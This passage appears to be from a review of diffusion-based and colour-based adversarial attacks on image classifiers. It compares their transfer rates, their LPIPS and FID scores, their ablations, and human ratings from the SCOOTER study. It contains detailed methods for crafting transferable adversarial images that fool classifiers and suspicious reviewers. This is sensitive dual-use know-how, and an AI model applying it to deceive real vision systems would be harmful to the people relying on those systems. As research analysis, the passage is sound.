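| Surrogate | ACA | DiffAttack | PI-FGSM | DI-FGSM | cAdv | ReColorAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 60.5% | 60.9% | 48.7% | 40.5% | 40.9% | 39.4% |
| Inception-v3 | 36.7% | 34.6% | 32.6% | 26.4% | 20.8% | 24.6% |
| Swin-B | 64.2% | 61.2% | 55.1% | 45.8% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| Mixer-B | 55.2% | 53.1% | 25.4% | 30.9% | 27.3% | 31.3% |

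The Inception-v3 row corrects the published averages, which are labelled as excluding the surrogate but include it. Excluding it lowers ACA's average from 41.8% to 36.7% and cAdv's from 26.8% to 20.8%. With this surrogate, DiffAttack's lead over PI-FGSM shrinks to two points, and its lead over the better colour attack halves to ten points.

PI-FGSM's 55.1% with Swin-B also calls for caution. Its LPIPS was 0.358 with that surrogate but between 0.136 and 0.147 with the others, so the attack probably ran at a different strength.

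These results include images that the classifiers got wrong even without an attack. The eleven classifiers misclassified an average of 10.6% of the unaltered photographs, and the larger Mixer misclassified 23.5%. When Pan and colleagues crafted cAdv images on Inception-v3, Mixer-B misclassified 20.3% of them, but it had already misclassified 17.5% of the originals. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) avoids this problem by using 5,000 images that every target classifies correctly before the attack.

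More seriously, the re-run leaves out NCF and SAE, the two earlier attacks that came closest to ACA in the original study. It shows that diffusion attacks beat two of the more restrained colour attacks at similar LPIPS, but doesn't repeat the comparison with the freest ones.

### Did ACA simply change the images more?

Jiang and colleagues partly fill this gap. They reprint Chen and colleagues' success rates rather than rerunning the attacks, but add similarity scores for the images crafted on ResNet-50. ACA's LPIPS was 0.37, compared with 0.40 for NCF and 0.43 for SAE. So ACA's transfer success rate was 17.6 points higher than NCF's, and its images were no further from the originals by this measure.

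ACA changed the local structure of images more than NCF or SAE did. Its score on SSIM, which measures structural similarity and equals 1 for identical images, was 0.61, compared with 0.83 for NCF and 0.79 for SAE. This is unsurprising, since NCF and SAE recolour images, which leaves edges in place, while ACA may bend them. No score is a neutral measure of change, so two attacks that match on one score may differ a great deal on another.

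The same attack can succeed far more often when it is allowed to make larger changes to an image. In *BlackboxBench* (2023), Parsimonious Attack, which queries its target and limits how much each pixel can change, succeeded 27% of the time with a limit of 1/255 and 100% of the time with a limit of 32/255. A comparison at default settings could therefore favor attacks whose defaults allow larger changes. Chen and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both ran the competing attacks at default or recommended settings.

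*Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes* (2022) proposes combining success and size in one score:

S = (1/N) Σ 1[g(x′ᵢ) ≠ yᵢ] · R(D(xᵢ, x′ᵢ))

Here g is the target classifier, D is a distance between the original and altered images, and R is the reward for a successful attack, which falls as D grows. A failed attack adds nothing.

The result depends on how fast the reward R falls as LPIPS rises. For simplicity, the scores here use the average LPIPS in the re-run with ResNet-50. If R is 1 − LPIPS, ACA scores 60.5 × 0.622 ≈ 37.6 and cAdv scores 40.9 × 0.844 ≈ 34.5. If R is 1 − 2 × LPIPS, ACA falls to 14.8 and cAdv to 28.1, so their order reverses. DiffAttack scores higher than both under either rule. The formula makes the trade-off between size of change and success explicit, but someone still has to decide how heavily to penalize visible change.

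Among the diffusion attacks in the re-run, ACA and DiffAttack offer the closest test of whether larger changes improve transfer. ACA's LPIPS was nearly three times DiffAttack's, yet its transfer rate was at most three points higher with any surrogate and slightly lower with ResNet-50. This suggests that larger changes are not the main source of transfer, but the two attacks also use different losses and search methods, which could hide a benefit from the larger changes.

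### The search and the generator

The search procedure can affect transfer more than the choice of permitted changes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested over a hundred attacks on a common set of images, mostly with an L∞ limit of 16/255. Their results allow a comparison in which the pixel limit, the surrogate and the images stay the same and only the search changes. These averages cover the seven undefended targets, without the ResNet-50 surrogate:

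| Pixel-limited attack | Search | Surrogate fooled | Average transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | repeated gradient steps | 99.6% | 19.6% |
| MI-FGSM | adds momentum | 99.9% | 34.3% |
| DI-FGSM | adds momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 50.9% |
| OPS | averages gradients over many random alterations | 99.8% | 96.5% |

All four attacks could have submitted the same images, so they had equal freedom, but their transfer ranged from under 20% to over 96%. ACA's 17.6-point lead over NCF is much smaller than that range. ACA also searches very differently from the attacks it was compared with. That difference alone could explain much of its lead, though neither comparison measures how much.

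OPS also weakens the general claim that restricting an attack makes it transfer less well. It can't recolour a wall or bend an outline, but it fooled a Swin transformer on 96.3% of images. However, its limit of 16/255 is generous, so this success doesn't show that its images look natural. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) notes that researchers have moved towards limits of 8/255 and 4/255 because 16/255 is now relatively easy for strong attacks.

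The same benchmark reverses the ranking of DiffAttack and DI-FGSM. In the IDATA paper, DiffAttack led by 20 points with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. On the seven undefended targets of Wang and colleagues, DI-FGSM led by 50.9% to 45.2%. Although the targets differ and the two ResNet-50 surrogates may have different weights, a reversal this large suggests that implementation details matter as much as the type of attack. Wang and colleagues also warn that comparing attacks from different categories can mislead, because an attacker can often combine them.

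ACA also differs from its rivals in using a diffusion model. Jiang and colleagues tested an attack that helps separate the effect of using a diffusion model from the effect of searching inside it. The attack, a version of Diff-PGD with momentum, adds limited pixel noise to a photograph and then passes the result through a diffusion model. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 57.5%, only two points below ACA, with a lower LPIPS of 0.29.

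The averages are similar, but the results on individual targets differ widely. Diff-PGD fooled ResNet-152 on 78.9% of images, 17 points more than ACA, but Swin-B on only 26.5%, about half ACA's rate. With the other three surrogates, ACA's average was 4 to 16 points higher than Diff-PGD's. Passing an image through a diffusion model is therefore not enough to make an attack transfer across architectures as well as ACA does. ACA's advantage may come from searching in the latent or from making larger changes, since the two attacks differ in both.

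### Testing the number of attributes

A fair test of Chen and colleagues' explanation would vary which attributes the attacker may change and hold everything else fixed. Their comparison varies the attributes, the generator, the search and the size of the change at once. The IDATA paper reports the size of the change more carefully, but it doesn't include a colour-only version of ACA or DiffAttack.

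Three studies come closer to isolating the effect of the number of attributes. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) tried to fool a gender classifier by editing faces with networks that control named attributes such as eyeglasses, age and skin complexion. Attacks that could adjust more attributes were more effective. To their surprise, however, the attacks became weaker when they chained several single-attribute networks together or otherwise made the edits more nonlinear. The way an attack combines attributes can therefore matter as well as the number of attributes.

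*Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* (2023) controls the size of the change more directly. It expands a set of facial attributes to 20 and reports that, under the same perturbation bound, the attack is stronger and succeeds in fewer steps. But the researchers also removed eight of the original attributes, including eyeglasses and hair colour, and added fourteen others, such as heavy make-up and a receding hairline. Some of the improvement could therefore come from better attributes rather than more of them.

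*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022) combined changes to hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation in ImageNet photographs. The attack applies the changes one after another, each with its own limit. Learning a good order raised success by an average of seven points over a random order. Because the limits are separate, each additional attribute also allows more total change, so this design doesn't distinguish the effect of using more attributes from the effect of a larger change.

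In all three studies the attack optimises against its target classifier, whereas Chen and colleagues' claim is about transfer to other classifiers. To test that claim, researchers could use one diffusion model and one search procedure to craft colour-only, texture-only, shape-only and combined versions of each image. They would need to match the versions on the amount of visible change, test them on classifiers not used to craft them, and count only images that people still gave the original label.

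## Later diffusion attacks and their ablation tests

ACA's small limit on the noise still allows large changes to the picture, so later diffusion attacks add stronger safeguards. Most edit a photograph and keep the result close to it by preserving its layout, storing the photograph in the noise or the model's weights, or allowing only coarse changes. Others generate new pictures and steer them towards a wrong label. These have no original, so fidelity may not apply, but they can still vary in how much they look like photographs.

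Most of the designers also ran ablation tests, in which they removed or varied one part of an attack and left the rest unchanged. This tests more directly than a comparison of different attacks whether realism lowers the success rate.

### Preserving the layout

A different team from ACA's, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, proposed DiffAttack. It inverts a photograph much as ACA does but stops early. It divides denoising into 20 steps and runs only the last five of them backwards, so the latent still holds the rough layout of the picture. The attack then adjusts this half-noisy latent for 30 iterations to minimise a sum of three losses:

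L = 10 · L_attack + 10,000 · L_transfer + 100 · L_structure

L_attack is the surrogate's cross-entropy loss with its sign reversed, so lowering it makes the surrogate do worse. The other two losses use attention maps from inside the diffusion network. A cross-attention map gives the strength of the link between a word in the prompt and each position in the picture. The prompt here is just the name of the correct class. DiffAttack averages these maps over the denoising steps and minimises the variance of the result:

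L_transfer = Var(average cross-attention map)

Suppose a picture has four positions, with attention of 0.7 on the dog and 0.1 on each of the other three. If the attack spreads the attention evenly, at 0.25 each, the variance falls from 0.0675 to zero and the network no longer links the word "dog" to any part of the picture. Chen and colleagues treat the diffusion model as a second surrogate, and expect an image that fools it to fool other classifiers.

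A self-attention map relates positions in the picture to one another, and it reflects structure more than colour. The last loss compares the map Sₜ of the altered latent with the map of an unaltered copy:

L_structure = ‖Sₜ − Sₜ(copy)‖²

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, DiffAttack cut the average accuracy of ten other classifiers from 89.0% to 39.2%. NCF, which recolours the whole image, cut it to 57.8%. The best pixel-limited attack in the comparison, S²I-FGSM, cut it to 40.9%, so DiffAttack transferred only slightly better. DiffAttack's images had a much lower FID than S²I-FGSM's, at 62.6 against 79.8, while the unaltered photographs had an FID of 57.8. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, two pixel-limited attacks transferred better than DiffAttack.

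The later IDATA comparison by Pan and colleagues contains the same DiffAttack results for ResNet-50, each subtracted from 100. It seems to reprint them, so the agreement between the two papers does not independently confirm the results.

The attention loss, the most original part of the design, contributes little. In an ablation with Inception-v3, the other classifiers were 70.0% accurate when the attack used neither a prompt nor this loss. Adding the prompt lowered their accuracy to 66.5%, and adding the loss lowered it another 1.1 points.

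### Storing the photograph in the noise or the model

Pan and colleagues' attack, SCA, replaces ACA's skip gradient with a random estimate. It also replaces ACA's DDIM inversion, which recovers the noise behind a photograph only approximately, with an inversion that is exact by construction. SCA first makes a noisy version zₜ of the photograph's latent at every noise level, drawing fresh random noise each time.

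A diffusion model that samples randomly would take each zₜ, predict an average value mₜ for the next latent, and add random noise of size σₜ. SCA instead works out the exact noise that leads from each recorded latent to the next:

nₜ = (zₜ₋₁ − mₜ) / σₜ

If the next recorded value is 0.70, the prediction is 0.64 and σₜ is 0.2, then nₜ is 0.3. Replaying the step gives 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. The attack keeps every nₜ fixed and changes only the starting latent, by at most 0.1 per value. If that change raises the prediction to 0.66, the same nₜ gives 0.72, still close to the original. The result can change less because the stored noise contains much of the picture.

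SCA also uses longer captions than ACA. Its captioner, the multimodal language model LLaVA-NeXT, describes the whole scene. Where ACA's captioner might mention only a coffee cup, LLaVA-NeXT also describes the spoon beside it and the pattern on the tablecloth.

In their own measurements, SCA's average LPIPS was 0.136 and ACA's was 0.597. Jiang and colleagues measured 0.37 for ACA, so LPIPS values from different papers are not comparable. SCA's published success rates are three to four points higher than ACA's, but SCA's averages include the surrogate model and ACA's don't. When the surrogate is excluded from both, the averages differ by at most 0.6 points for each of the four surrogates. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, for example, SCA averages 59.3% and ACA 59.5%.

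SCA therefore transferred as well as ACA while staying less than a quarter as far from the original image. Much of what ACA changes seems not to improve transfer, although the two attacks also use different samplers and gradients.

Jiang and colleagues store the photograph in the diffusion model instead. They call their attack Adversary Preferences Alignment (APA) because they treat visual consistency and attack success as two preferences of the attacker. These preferences conflict, and optimizing both in one objective can raise attack success by degrading the picture. APA therefore optimizes them in separate stages.

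The first stage leaves the diffusion model's weights θ alone and trains a small set of extra weights Δθ to maximise

R = −E‖ε − ε_{θ+Δθ}(zₜ, t, c)‖²

This is the usual diffusion training task, estimating the noise ε in a noisy latent zₜ given a caption c, but applied to a single photograph. This makes the output less sensitive to changes in the noise.

In the second stage, the attack searches the starting noise with momentum, as ACA does, but with two additions. The first acts during the last ten denoising steps, when the attack also shifts the network's noise estimate:

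ε̂ = ε − √(1−αₜ) · sign(gₜ)

Here gₜ is a running total of scaled gradients from the surrogate. A half-denoised latent would confuse the surrogate, so it sees a blend of the original latent z₀ and the current guess ẑ₀ at the finished one:

z_in = √(1−αₜ) · z₀ + (1 − √(1−αₜ)) · ẑ₀

When √(1−αₜ) is 0.3, the blend is 30% original and 70% guess. The original has more weight at noisier steps, where the guess is less reliable.

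The second addition makes the attack less specific to the surrogate. APA averages the finished picture with the guess from each step, randomly pads, resizes and brightens the results, and averages the gradients from all of them. The perturbation then has to work on many versions of the picture. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the best version of APA fooled the nine other classifiers 88.0% of the time, with an LPIPS of 0.23.

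### Allowing only coarse changes

IDATA combines an exact gradient with a limit on detail. Pan and colleagues avoid the usual memory cost of such a gradient by denoising two copies of the latent, zˣ and zʸ, and updating each with the help of the other:

uˣ = aₜ · zˣ + bₜ · ε(zʸ)

uʸ = aₜ · zʸ + bₜ · ε(uˣ)

The coefficients aₜ and bₜ are fixed for each step. The program then mixes the copies slightly to keep them together:

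new zˣ = p · uˣ + (1−p) · uʸ

new zʸ = p · uʸ + (1−p) · new zˣ

with p = 0.93. Each line changes one copy using only the other, so the program can solve the lines in reverse order and recover the earlier latents exactly. It recomputes them when it needs them instead of storing them. Peak memory fell from 37.9 to 13.1 gigabytes, and average success hardly changed, at 67.1% before and 67.3% after.

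IDATA limits the detail in its changes by applying a Haar wavelet transform to the latent. The transform replaces each 2 by 2 block of values a, b, c and d with one coarse number, (a + b + c + d)/2, and three numbers that describe differences within the block. The attack may alter only the coarse number, which leaves a quarter as many numbers to adjust. Raising the coarse number by 0.2 raises each of the four values by 0.1.

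IDATA makes 20 iterations of 0.01 each, starting 20 steps into a 50-step diffusion process, and minimises

L = −(surrogate's loss on both copies) + λ · (LPIPS of both copies), with λ = 2

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averaged 62.7% on the ten other classifiers at an LPIPS of 0.133, slightly better than DiffAttack's 60.9% and 0.137.

Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, dispense with denoising altogether. Their attack, LTA, uses only the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion. It encodes the photograph, adjusts the latent for 150 steps and decodes the result, minimising

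−(average surrogate loss over four random resizings and crops) + 10 · mean(max(0, |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| − 16/255))

Every ten steps, the attack also blurs the accumulated change to the latent with a small Gaussian filter, which removes fine detail. The random resizing matters because the decoder produces 256 by 256 pixel images and most classifiers take 224 by 224.

LTA's attacks on ResNet-50 transferred to eight other classifiers, fooling them 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 82.2% for BFA, the best rival, and 45.9% for DiffAttack. The second term in the formula discourages pixel changes above 16/255 but doesn't prevent them. Shaar and colleagues report an average signal-to-noise ratio that corresponds to a typical pixel error of about 0.077, which is above the nominal limit of 0.063 (16/255). BFA's typical error was about 0.045, so LTA's lead comes partly from changing the pixels more.

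### Sampling adversarial images

Some attacks draw images at random from a distribution that favours adversarial ones. *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective* (2023) introduced one that Fazlija and colleagues call AdvPP. Its distribution is a product of two terms:

p(x′) ∝ p_victim(x′) · p_distance(x′)

*Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) makes the probability of an adversarial image x′ proportional to the product of exp(−c · f(x′, y_target)) and exp(−D(x, x′)). Here f falls as the classifier moves towards the attacker's chosen label, y_target, and D is the distance from the original image, x. The likeliest image has the lowest c · f + D, so c sets the weight given to fooling the classifier relative to staying close to the original.

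Suppose one candidate has f = 2 and D = 1, and another has f = 0.5 and D = 3. With c = 1, the totals cf + D are 3 and 3.5, and the closer image is about 1.6 times as likely as the other. With c = 2, the totals are 5 and 4, and the more damaging image is about 2.7 times as likely. If D is the squared L2 distance, the second term gives a bell curve around the original. AdvPP instead uses a generative model centred on the original, so an image counts as close if the model assigns it a high probability as a variation of that photograph.

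Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, drop the original altogether. They ask a diffusion model for a picture of some class, such as a mushroom, and guide it towards one that the classifier mislabels. An ordinary denoising step draws the next image from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σₜ². To favour images that the classifier gives a wrong label y_a, AdvDiff multiplies this distribution by p(y_a | x), the classifier's probability for that label. If log p(y_a | x) is roughly linear near μ, with slope g, the product is proportional to

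exp(−(x−μ)²/(2σₜ²) + g · (x−μ))

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of μ + σₜ² · g. Guidance therefore amounts to a small push at each step:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log p(y_a | xₜ₋₁)

The strength s is 0.7 for ImageNet. If σₜ² is 0.04 and the slope is 2, the push is 0.04 × 0.7 × 2 = 0.056. Dai and colleagues argue that many such small pushes disturb generation less than the sign-based steps of other attacks.

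AdvDiff also improves the starting noise. After finishing a picture, it computes the classifier's gradient at that picture, adds a multiple of the gradient to the noise and generates again, for five rounds. ACA's skip gradient likewise applies a gradient from the finished picture directly to the starting noise.

AdvDiff fooled ResNet-50 99.8% of the time. Its images had an FID of 16.2, compared with 12.3 for the same generator without guidance. An attack counts as successful when the classifier's label differs from the one the attacker asked the generator for, so if the generator draws the wrong thing, a correct answer from the classifier also counts as a success. GAN-based attacks often drew the target class instead of the requested one, and Dai and colleagues say that AdvDiff rarely does.

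Collins, French and colleagues (2025) argue in *NatADiff* that AdvDiff's guidance barely changes the generated image, and that the result is an ordinary small perturbation hidden in it. The LPIPS of 0.03 that Dai and colleagues report for AdvDiff fits this description. They presumably measured it against the unguided image, since there is no photograph to compare it with.

NatADiff aims for mistakes of the kind that classifiers make on real photographs. A classifier may have learned to treat the ocean as a sign of a shark, for example, and so misjudge a shark lying on sand. To exploit such shortcuts, Collins and colleagues guide the picture towards the boundary between the true class and the wrong one. At each step they combine

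ε(xₜ) + (1−m) · ω · v_true + m · ρ · v_both

where v_true is the change in the noise estimate when the prompt names the true class, v_both is the change when it names both classes, ω and ρ set the strength of each, and m, between 0 and 1, sets the mixture. They add a gradient from the classifier, averaged over several transformed copies of the picture so that fragile pixel patterns cancel out.

According to Collins and colleagues, NatADiff fools the classifier it targets about as often as other leading attacks do, and it transfers much better to other classifiers. Its images are also closer, as measured by FID, to real photographs that classifiers get wrong. But NatADiff deliberately adds features of the wrong class to the picture, and the more it adds, the less certain it is that people would still give the picture its intended label.

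### Tightening one restriction at a time

IDATA and LTA provide the clearest ablations, because in each case the designers switched a single restriction on and reported both success and LPIPS:

| Attack | Restriction added | Average success | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDATA, ordinary denoising | coarse changes only | 67.1% → 64.4% | 0.162 → 0.143 |
| IDATA, two-copy denoising | coarse changes only | 67.3% → 65.0% | 0.159 → 0.138 |
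| LTA, without random resizing | blurring of the latent change | 96.8% → 82.0% | 0.369 → 0.204 |
| LTA, with random resizing | blurring of the latent change | 98.1% → 90.3% | 0.387 → 0.237 |

All four rows show a trade-off. In IDATA, the unrestricted version can also make every coarse change, so the restriction can only remove options. In both of Pan and colleagues' comparisons, confining the attack to coarse changes lowered transfer by between two and three points, although they say it improves transfer.

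IDATA's restriction also makes the change smaller. Over 20 iterations with a step size of 0.01, the attack can move a coarse number by at most 0.2, which moves each latent value by at most 0.1. An attack that alters the latent values directly with the same step size could move each by up to 0.2. If the ablation kept the step size the same, part of the fall in LPIPS comes from halving the change rather than from removing detail.

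LTA's success falls more steeply because blurring changes the picture more. Blurring also lowered FID, from 122 to 85 when random resizing was off, so the images moved closer to ordinary photographs as well as to their originals. The averages include the surrogate, which LTA nearly always fools, so they slightly understate the drop in success on other classifiers.

Blurring weakened the attack by 14.8 points without random resizing but only 7.8 points with it, for a similar improvement in LPIPS. A restriction may therefore weaken an attack much more with one search procedure than with another.

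In most sweeps over a range of settings, attack success rose as image quality fell. When Shaar and colleagues widened the Gaussian blur, success fell from 97.8% to 82.3% and the images improved. Only the blur's spread mattered, not the size of the filter that approximates it. Raising the number of optimisation steps from 50 to 200 steadily increased success, LPIPS and FID.

In IDATA, larger step sizes raised both success and distortion. Above the chosen step size of 0.01, success rose very little while distortion grew faster. Starting the attack from a noisier latent had a similar effect. Pan and colleagues set an LPIPS ceiling of 0.14. Starting 20 steps into the diffusion process gave the best transfer below that ceiling, and starting 24 steps in exceeded it.

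The DiffAttack paper makes the same argument about depth. If inversion goes too far, the attack distorts the picture, and if it stops too soon, the latent is too close to the finished image to leave room for an attack. Before the other safeguards were added, inverting ten steps instead of five raised FID from 66.7 to 97.9. Those safeguards, including the self-attention loss, lowered FID only from 66.7 to 62.3. Limiting the depth of inversion therefore did much more to keep DiffAttack's images realistic than the attention maps did.

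APA behaves similarly. As Jiang and colleagues increased the number of denoising steps with extra guidance, attack success rose and image quality fell. They settled on ten steps. In their one-stage version, attack success also fell as they gave similarity more weight.

For generated images, the comparison has to use FID instead of distance from an original. Dai and colleagues tested a version of AdvDiff that pushes away from the correct label instead of towards a chosen wrong one. They crafted the images on ResNet-50:

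| Version | FID | ResNet-152 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiff, chosen wrong label | 16.2 | 20.5% | 14.9% | 17.8% |
| AdvDiff, any wrong label | 22.8 | 52.0% | 42.7% | 36.0% |

The second version transfers two to three times as well, but its images are further from real ones, as measured by FID. Dai and colleagues also found that stronger guidance makes the attack succeed more often until the images become unrealistic, and that extra rounds of adjusting the noise help the attack but reduce image quality.

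An attack can fail if it is constrained too tightly. In the SCA paper, Pan and colleagues varied the caption for a photograph of a coffee cup. The image drifted from the original with a short caption and stayed close to it with a detailed one. With no caption, the image was almost identical to the photograph and did not fool the classifier, which they attribute to an overly strong constraint. This is a single example, and the result is odd because the caption was supposed to keep the image close to the original, yet the image stayed closest without one.

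None of these tests checked at each setting whether people still gave the images their original labels. If looser settings change the subject of a picture more often, realism reduces attack success by less than it appears to in these tests.

### Restraint that costs nothing

The trade-off between attack success and closeness to the original image does not hold at every setting. When Pan and colleagues raised the weight on IDATA's LPIPS penalty, the images came closer to the originals, as expected, but success rose until the weight reached 2 and declined only after that.

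A heavier penalty doesn't allow any new images, so the gain must come from better transfer or from an easier search. One plausible reason is that the penalty discourages changes that make the picture look worse and affect only the surrogate classifier.

Other kinds of freedom also did not improve attack success. In IDATA, more exaggerated prompts generally raised LPIPS and left success about the same. In LTA, raising the nominal pixel limit from 4/255 to 32/255 kept average success between 89.5% and 89.9%, while the images became slightly worse. That limit is only a mild penalty, so this result is little evidence of how much a strict limit would reduce success.

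The remaining way to improve an attack is to search better. Jiang and colleagues added APA's components one at a time, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Version of APA | Average transfer |
|---|---|
| Search of the starting noise only | 48.3% |
| With guidance during denoising | 54.9% |
| With averaging over intermediate pictures | 62.4% |
| With both | 75.3% |
| With both and a gradient through every step | 88.0% |

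The figure in the first row is below ACA's 59.5%, even though APA allows each noise value to change four times as much. Storing the photograph in the model's weights probably makes the attack harder, because the model tends to pull the picture back toward the original. The other components more than make up for this.

They also do so without making the images less faithful. LPIPS, where lower means closer to the original, was 0.25 for the version with 75.3% success and 0.23 for the version with 88.0%, compared with 0.37 for ACA. The 75.3% and 88.0% versions also differ in the number of diffusion steps.

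Jiang and colleagues also tested APA by altering only the numerical form of the prompt, not the noise. The transfer success rate fell from 88.0% to 62.1%, and LPIPS fell from 0.23 to 0.09. Earlier tests of DiffAttack had also shown that changes to the prompt transfer poorly. An attacker using APA still has to choose between transfer success and closeness to the original image, but even the prompt-only version transferred slightly better than ACA, with about a quarter of its LPIPS.

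## Human judgements of the images

Viewers can usually tell that an unrestricted attack has altered a picture, at least when they are looking for alterations. The best evidence is the SCOOTER study by Fazlija and colleagues, in which 346 people rated images from six attacks. Earlier user studies gave results more favourable to the attacks, but participants in most of them answered different questions.

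### How the SCOOTER study worked

Fazlija and colleagues recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays participants in research, and ran a separate experiment for each attack. SAE had 74 raters, cAdv and NCF had 61 each, and DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA had 50 each. Participants first had to pass a colour-blindness test and pick out the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. Each then rated 50 untouched photographs and 50 attacked ones in random order, seeing one image at a time without the original beside it. Six more images served as attention checks.

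The scale ran from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), with 0 for "unsure". An earlier outline of the project, *How Real Is Real?* (2024), explains that if viewers could answer only "real" or "modified", an attack with flawless images might get the same score as one whose images barely convince the average person.

All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 classifier that had been adversarially trained against pixel changes of up to 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues picked 2,966 ImageNet photographs that this model classified correctly with high confidence. Each showed exactly one ImageNet object and no sign of editing. They ran the attacks with published or default settings, and raters saw only the images that had fooled the model.

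| Attack | Fooled the model | Rating of attacked images | Rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| SAE | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

(The gaps come from unrounded ratings.) The smallest gap, AdvPP's, is more than five times SCOOTER's tolerance of 0.2.

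NCF fooled the model most often but people least often, and AdvPP did the reverse. Fazlija and colleagues had expected more sophisticated attacks to produce better-looking images, and the diffusion attacks mostly did. But SAE, the simplest of the six attacks, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack.

The attacks left different visible flaws. NCF often tinted the whole picture strongly, while cAdv left distinctive patches of colour and SAE left a subtler greyish cast. DiffAttack sometimes smoothed textures unnaturally or garbled written text. AdvPP sharpened edges and deformed backgrounds. ACA produced what Fazlija and colleagues call entirely new images that "only vaguely resemble their original input image", often with an abstract-looking main object and a sparse background. Raters did not have the original for comparison, so the poor resemblance can't explain ACA's low ratings, and the images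 must have looked wrong in themselves.

The ratings of real photographs also ranged from 0.59 alongside AdvPP's images to 1.03 alongside NCF's, although every experiment drew on the same 2,966 photographs. Raters probably found real photographs more convincing beside obvious fakes and doubted them more beside subtle ones. They also took longer over AdvPP and ACA, at more than 8 seconds per image compared with about 6 or 7 for the other attacks. Because the ratings of real photographs varied, the gap between them and the ratings of attacked images is a better measure than the latter alone. SAE and ACA rank in a different order on the two measures, and Fazlija and colleagues treat them as about equal.

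### What failing an equivalence test means

An ordinary significance test assumes that two groups are the same unless the data show a difference. A small or noisy study may miss a difference that exists, so an attack could pass just because too few people rated it. Fazlija and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes the opposite, that the ratings of real and attacked images differ by more than 0.2. The attack passes only if the data rule out a difference that large in either direction.

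Showing that attacked and real images are rated within 0.2 of each other takes two one-sided tests. All six attacks easily passed the first, which checks whether the data rule out attacked images being rated more than 0.2 *above* real ones. All six failed the second, which checks whether the data rule out attacked images being rated more than 0.2 *below* real ones, with a p-value of 1.000.

Failing the test does not by itself prove a difference. Suppose a small study measures a gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.15. The measured gap is within the margin, but the true gap could easily be 0.25, which is outside it, so the attack fails with a p-value of about 0.25. The study would need more raters to settle whether the true gap is within the margin.

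Fazlija and colleagues come close to blurring this distinction when they take the six failures as evidence that real images get higher ratings. Their conclusion is still correct, because the p-values are so extreme. Reversing a one-sided test gives a p-value of one minus the original. If the original rounds to 1.000, a test of the opposite assumption, that the gap is no more than 0.2, would therefore give a p-value below 0.001 and reject that assumption. The gaps are also large, and one of 2.72 on a scale only four points long is hard to blame on noise.

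The margin of 0.2 is debatable. To choose it, Fazlija and colleagues drew 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of the first three experiments and looked at how much the average rating of real photographs varied. The widest range, from 0.75 to 1.11, was in the SAE experiment. The margin therefore reflects how much averages fluctuate, not how large a difference would make a viewer suspicious. The choice doesn't matter for these six attacks, which would all have failed even with a margin of 1.

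### How far the ratings generalise

SCOOTER's raters knew to look for modified images. The study's title on Prolific was "How good are you at detecting modified images?", and a leaderboard ranked people by how many images they rated correctly. The instructions listed unnatural colours, greyscale and unusually sharp edges as signs of modification. Someone scrolling through holiday pictures would presumably notice much less, so SCOOTER's ratings are most relevant to an attacker who has to get past a suspicious human reviewer.

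The preliminary check also removed people who were bad at spotting edits, but this seems to have mattered little. When Fazlija and colleagues added seven people who had got only four of the six pairs right to the cAdv experiment, the gap changed from 2.59 to 2.54. The participants were young, with a median age of 29, and South Africans were overrepresented. Ratings varied somewhat with age, but no age group's averages contradicted the main result.

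A more serious worry is that the attacks targeted a robust model, which Fazlija and colleagues suggest may force them to make larger changes than an ordinary model would. They note that the images in the original papers look less distorted than theirs. Their choice of photographs adds to the problem, because the model was especially confident about them and an attack had to lower its confidence further.

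Using a robust classifier as the target probably affects some attacks more than others. SAE widens its range of saturation shifts until the attack succeeds, so a classifier that is harder to fool leads to stranger colours. ACA runs for ten iterations within the same noise limit whatever the target, so a robust classifier may change which of its images succeed but can't push the attack past that limit. Repeating the study on an ordinary classifier would show whether the attacks are affected differently, but the raters alone would cost about £215 per attack.

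Raters saw only successful images, which also weakens the comparison between attacks. They judged NCF on nearly the whole collection but AdvPP on only the 241 photographs where it worked, which may well be the ones that needed the least alteration. Comparing the attacks only on photographs where all of them succeeded would remove any advantage this gave AdvPP, but it might leave few images.

SCOOTER's definition requires that people still give the altered image its original label, but the study asked raters only whether the image looked modified, not what it showed. ACA's success rate of 42.8% could therefore include images in which the original object had become something else.

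### Visibility, success and transfer

Fazlija and colleagues conclude that success against the model does not correlate with imperceptibility, but their averages suggest something closer to a trade-off. The six attacks' ranks by success and by size of the gap have a correlation of 0.71, so the more successful attacks tended to be easier to spot. With only six attacks, this could be chance, and the selection of images described above may have contributed to it.

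Transfer shows no such pattern. Fazlija and colleagues took the images that had fooled the robust model and tested them on four classifiers without adversarial training: an ordinary ResNet-50 and three vision transformers. Averaging the error rates over the four gives:

| Attack | Gap in ratings | Average error of four other classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 1.11 | 11.5% |
| ACA | 1.87 | 68.0% |
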